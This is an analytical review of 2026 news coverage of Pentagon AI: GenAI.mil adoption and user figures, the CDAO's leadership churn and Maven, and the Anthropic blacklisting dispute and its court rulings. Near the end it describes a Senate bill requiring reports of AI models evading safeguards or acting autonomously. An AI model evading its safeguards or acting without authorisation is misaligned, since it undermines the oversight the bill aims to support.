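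That is too strong. For a general question, a selection of web pages with citations may well be better than the model's memory, and the official conceded that Google had probably chosen fairly authoritative sources. Turning the setting off wouldn't remove the web's influence either, because commercial models learn from a great deal of web text. The objection is much more convincing for work that depends on a specific source. Someone who needs the current edition of a maintenance manual should not get an answer from a web page that resembles it.

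Google replied that GenAI.mil uses "multimodal RAG," meaning that it can work with images and other media as well as text. It also linked to a document on how it curates its index, but did not answer the specific questions. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which was responsible for the portal, gave no interviews and did not respond to detailed questions before publication. DefenseScoop had sent those questions only the day before, so the lack of a response meant little at first. It became more significant by February, when Vincent wrote that the department had still been "broadly unforthcoming" after several rounds of inquiries.

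#### How much the interviews can show

Interviews like these are a good way to find problems. When people of different ranks and services independently say that they received no training, many others very likely received none either. Another user could also confirm the pop-up and the default setting. Because the sources were anonymous, they could contradict a policy that the defense secretary had personally promoted.

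The interviews can't show how common any opinion was. The story doesn't give the number of people interviewed, and those willing to risk talking to a reporter may have had stronger feelings than their colleagues. Some may also have had a stake in the outcome. The only source quoted by name, Army veteran Tyler Saltsman, runs EdgeRunner AI, which builds AI systems for the military. He warned that users can't inspect what a commercial model learned from, which is close to the problem that the Army's bill of materials was meant to address. One official complained that the portal could do less than NIPRGPT, which the department was shutting down, but readers can't tell whether that official had worked on the older tools.

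The story remained the main public account of the launch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) looked back at the launch for *Fortune* the following September, in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, and credited DefenseScoop for the details of the pop-up and the suspected hack. The article brought those details to a larger audience but did not independently confirm them, so the suspicion of a hack still rests on one official's description of one office.

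### Counting users

In DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, Vincent cited a Pentagon official who said the portal had reached 1.1 million unique users by February 2, 2026. Every branch except the Coast Guard had made it their preferred AI platform. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool. The Navy called GenAI.mil "mandated." The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, while the Army let its people keep using their older models.

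GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the department gave the figure as 1.7 million on August 31, and Mazol repeated it on September 22. If these numbers are right, the portal gained about 600,000 users between February and July and then hardly any over the summer.

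These figures may be wrong, or may not all measure the same thing. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more users in a single week than Mazol had given for the portal's entire existence. In June, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had described 1.5 million people as "daily users," but Mazol estimated in September that about half a million people, or roughly one in six of the department's 3 million personnel, used generative AI nearly every day. Constantin also dated the 80,000 to the portal's launch, whereas Mazol was describing the start of the administration, almost a year earlier.

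Even an accurate count of unique users would be weak evidence that the portal is useful. It would count someone who followed the pop-up once out of curiosity the same as the corporal who wrote his company's procedures with the portal. Hegseth had ordered everyone to log in, so the total partly measures obedience. Mazol's figure of half a million daily users is more informative because people rarely return every day to a tool that doesn't help them, though some may do so because a boss insists. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. The department could learn much more by timing the same tasks with and without the portal and counting the errors, but none of the figures officials released come from such a comparison. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November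 that early results from military AI have in some cases fallen short of the hype.

The Pentagon did provide training. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a CDAO team that by July was helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division fit the portal into their work. Heavy use brought back the shortage of computing power that Task Force Lima had warned about. At the September conference where Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department lacked the capacity to put AI into everything and needed to match the size of a model to the job.

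### ChatGPT, Grok and the official with a better computer at home

For almost nine months, Gemini was the only commercial model family on the portal. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join it in early July. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that ChatGPT and Grok both arrived on August 31. Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all won frontier AI contracts with the department in 2025, but Anthropic's Claude was missing from the portal because of a dispute with the Pentagon.

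The department cleared both new models for sensitive unclassified data. The military version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside the secure environment, and OpenAI does not train its models on that data. This answers, for ChatGPT, a question people had asked Vincent and Lawrence in December.

Less than two weeks later, Vincent asked officials at a defense technology conference about their progress. One, who again spoke anonymously, urged the department to "not oversell where we are in the AI journey." The official paid for Claude personally and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

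This would be a twelvefold difference, but it is one person's estimate and nobody timed the work. It also compares two whole working environments. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to other software more than the quality of its models. The portal had no API (an interface that lets other programs use a model), could not build agents (AI set up to carry out tasks) and could not work inside an email inbox.

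Part of this was wrong, or at least out of date. Staff had created 100,000 agents on the portal by April, and the photograph at the top of Vincent's article shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors to build them. Perhaps the official lacked access to these features or did not consider them agents.

Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives some support to the second explanation in *Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop commentary on the portal. Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a news briefing every morning but could not email it to anyone. The API existed but often failed to connect. The portal could analyze survey results quickly and well, but it couldn't produce a spreadsheet, so users often had to copy the text and make one themselves.

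## Her reporting on who runs and supplies the Pentagon's AI

The CDAO, which runs GenAI.mil, has changed chiefs often. Hicks set it up in early 2022 by merging the JAIC with the chief data officer's staff and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers who worked on urgent technical problems. Craig Martell, its first permanent head, came from the ride-hailing company Lyft and left in April 2024. Radha Plumb succeeded him and left when the Biden administration ended. Douglas Matty took the job in spring 2025 and left by the end of the year. Cameron Stanley has held it since January 2026.

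The CDAO also moved down the hierarchy in August 2025, when the department transferred it from the deputy secretary of defense to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified blacklisting the company. He has therefore had a great deal of influence over both the Pentagon's AI office and its choice of suppliers.

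### Advana, the data exercises and Maven

Advana, a data platform that the CDAO took over when the office was created, gathers information from the department's many separate business systems, such as those for money, supplies and personnel, so that staff can analyze it in one place. In the Global Information Dominance Experiments, military commands test how well they can share data and act on it. The experiments support Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services and with allies. Advana and the experiments both address a version of the problem behind the 2021 data library bill, which is that people who need the department's data often can't access it.

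The Maven Smart System has become the best known of the office's systems. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to have AI pick out objects in drone video, and Palantir, a data analysis company, built the current software. Commanders use it to combine intelligence, follow the battlefield and direct forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Maven's use and funding surged in 2026, largely because the department's leaders had ordered that it become a program of record (a formal program with its own place in the budget). DefenseScoop also lists her story on the Marine Corps' plans to give more of its people Maven accounts. Until 2026, Maven relied partly on Anthropic's Claude.

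### The frontier contracts and Anthropic's two limits

In summer 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, for work with frontier models. Vincent reported in DefenseScoop's *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon’s threat to blacklist Anthropic* (February 27, 2026) that Anthropic's Claude was the only one of the four companies' models used in the department's classified work, through a partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon therefore depended more on Anthropic than on the other three companies, although it liked Anthropic's terms the least.

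Those terms were already looser than Anthropic's terms for commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in fall 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials made the same demand of the other three companies, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

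Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits to Michael in a series of emails. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company worried that lawmakers had written existing law before AI changed what the government could do with information about Americans. For example, the Pentagon can already collect social media posts and concealed carry permits, and AI could make these records far more revealing.

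The Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Officials told Axios that the limits left too many gray areas to be workable. Michael wrote on social media that the department shouldn't have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

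If Parnell was right, the two sides agreed about what the military should do but disagreed about who could hold it to that. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than Parnell's statement suggests. Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, so a later defense secretary could use Claude in one without breaking the law or the contract. Michael's complaint about permission also has some basis. He told the California court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception. This is Michael's own account, and it describes an offer of exceptions, but calling a company would be of little use to an officer facing a drone swarm.

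It is also unclear how much the limits protected anyone. The court found that they were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits technically. This gives the Pentagon less reason to fear interference, but it also means Anthropic probably would not have known if someone broke the rules.

### What the experts told her

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused and said the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. A department can worry about a supplier because it needs the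 product, so the threats don't quite contradict each other. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon then wanted to keep using, for up to six months, a product it treated as dangerous.

In Vincent's February story, published on the day of the deadline, an anonymous former senior defense official called the threat "beyond punitive" and predicted that Palantir would have to pull Claude out of Maven. The official put the chance of unexpected and bad consequences for the military at nearly 100%. Other vendors would also have to check whether they used Claude, as many government programmers reportedly did.

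Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more moderate. He said the Pentagon was entitled to cancel a contract whose terms didn't suit it, but that punishing a company for keeping its safeguards could discourage others from working with the military. In a survey of 1,976 American adults that his organization had commissioned, 50% thought penalizing Anthropic would be government overreach and 35% thought it necessary for national security.

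Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, said that Anthropic trains Claude's guardrails into the model from the beginning, so removing them would require different training and might change every version of Claude. He describes the guardrails well, but according to the court record, the dispute was over contract terms, which Anthropic could have changed without retraining anything. Hansen's objection would matter if Claude itself refused lawful military requests.

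Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, questioned whether the designation would be legal. He named the two laws that Hegseth would later use. One covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and Toh could not see how an adversary would exploit limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He also asked whether the Pentagon had tried less intrusive measures, such as canceling the contract.

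The experts all criticized the threat to some degree. For the Pentagon's side, Vincent drew on social media posts and a senior official who described its final offer. Pentagon spokespersons gave her no comment that day. The story therefore covers the objections better than the Pentagon's reasoning, much of which became public only in court.

That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determinations on March 3.

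### The move to other models

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use," the kind of term Anthropic had refused.

Michael told Vincent and other reporters on September 10 that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. All of the Maven work had moved months earlier, he said. Vincent reported his argument that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading model changes so often. This is probably his most persuasive reason for the migration, and it doesn't depend on who was right about the two limits, but it is a reason to add suppliers rather than exclude one.

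Michael also said that people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. He gave no test results, and he had a clear interest in describing the change as a success. The 90% figure is his own estimate, and he did not explain whether it counted systems, users or something else. His account of a smooth move conflicts with the anonymous official's February prediction of disaster, and neither of them offered evidence that an outsider could check. Vincent's next story on the dispute, in October, does not establish whether the department met its deadline.

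### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on March 9. The wording of the laws explains much of what followed:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under this law.

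Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She held that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk and that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for protected speech, and had denied it due process by acting without a prior hearing. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

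She found little evidence behind the designation. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo dated March 2, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. But Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests every new version before using it. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

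Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government's lawyers had already retreated from part of Hegseth's order, telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* in the law firm publication Wiley Connect.

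The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the exclusion under the 2018 law. It refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, and on September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the phrase "any person" includes a supplier with good intentions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works simply by training it. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but thought its motives were irrelevant. On the point about installed models, it noted that the department could not use old versions forever and that Anthropic shapes each new one.

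Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", which appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", means deliberate subversion and does not cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract. Under the majority's reading, she warned, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her objection is serious because almost any software company that updates its product could fall within the majority's definition.

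The different laws explain only part of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, but the two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, while Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Michael's memo offers some support for both findings, since he objected to Anthropic's terms and also cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." His complaint about the press fits poorly with the majority's finding, although the refusal alone might well have led to the same result.

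In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work on them, but it cannot order a bootmaker that supplies the Army, for example, to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Neither case is over. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction was still pending in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

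### The former officials' brief

Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief on October 20 asking the court to grant that rehearing. Vincent (2026) reported their arguments in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, with a contribution from Madison Alder of FedScoop. The group describes itself as bipartisan, though the three members Vincent names, Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, all held their best-known posts under Democratic presidents.

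The former officials called the national security rationale a pretext. The dates give that claim some support, because Hegseth announced the penalty on social media three days before Michael's memo. The former officials also argued that a proper process would have examined the two uses Anthropic had refused. In their view, the Pentagon had not explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could conduct it lawfully. The Pentagon could reply that it had disclaimed any such plan, but it did not comment before Vincent published.

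Their warning that the ruling threatens every defense contractor follows from the majority's broad reading of the law. But they went too far in saying no other court could revisit the decision, because Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### A Senate bill on the companies' models

The lawsuits concern how much a supplier may restrict the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published on October 8, describes a bill on what the Pentagon should know about its suppliers, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat.

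The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules, mainly for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose:

- who can access a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training;
- any suspected sabotage, theft or unauthorized access;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt.

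Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

The two sponsors gave Vincent different reasons for the bill. Gillibrand worried that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without guardrails, while Banks wanted to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. The provisions Vincent described fit Banks's aim better. They would give the Pentagon much more information about the models it buys but would not limit how it uses them, so the bill would not settle the argument over Anthropic's two limits.

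### The office that stopped listing its leaders

By November the Pentagon was sharing less about its own AI office. In September, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," and the CDAO became the SIO. Stanley said the office's programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. Its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil, and the staff kept changing the site's contents.

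For her November 24 story, Vincent compared the new public site with earlier versions. The leadership page now listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had listed other officials and positions. Her story also links to an organization chart from February 2025, before the office moved under Michael and before its last two changes of chief. Pentagon spokespersons didn't provide a newer chart or an updated list of leaders.

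The spokespersons also would not confirm who was running Maven for the office. DefenseScoop had reported the appointment of a new program director in August. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer held the job, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. The spokespersons did not confirm Solsbury's current role, so the source is the only evidence that she left, and Vincent did not name a successor. The claim about empty posts is plausible, given the earlier vacancies in the office's Responsible AI Division, but Vincent had no document confirming it.

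Savan Kong, the department's first chief experience officer and now head of an AI startup, told Vincent that reorganizations were normal but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail." He and others said that companies, Congress and the troops who depend on the office's tools need to know who is accountable for them. A former military official said that because AI is now used to plan and carry out missions around the world, secrecy raises the risk of people misusing it.

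Neither of them cited a case where the missing names had caused harm. The Pentagon may also have appointed a new Maven director without announcing it. But a congressional staffer with a question about Maven in late November could not have found out from the website whom to ask.
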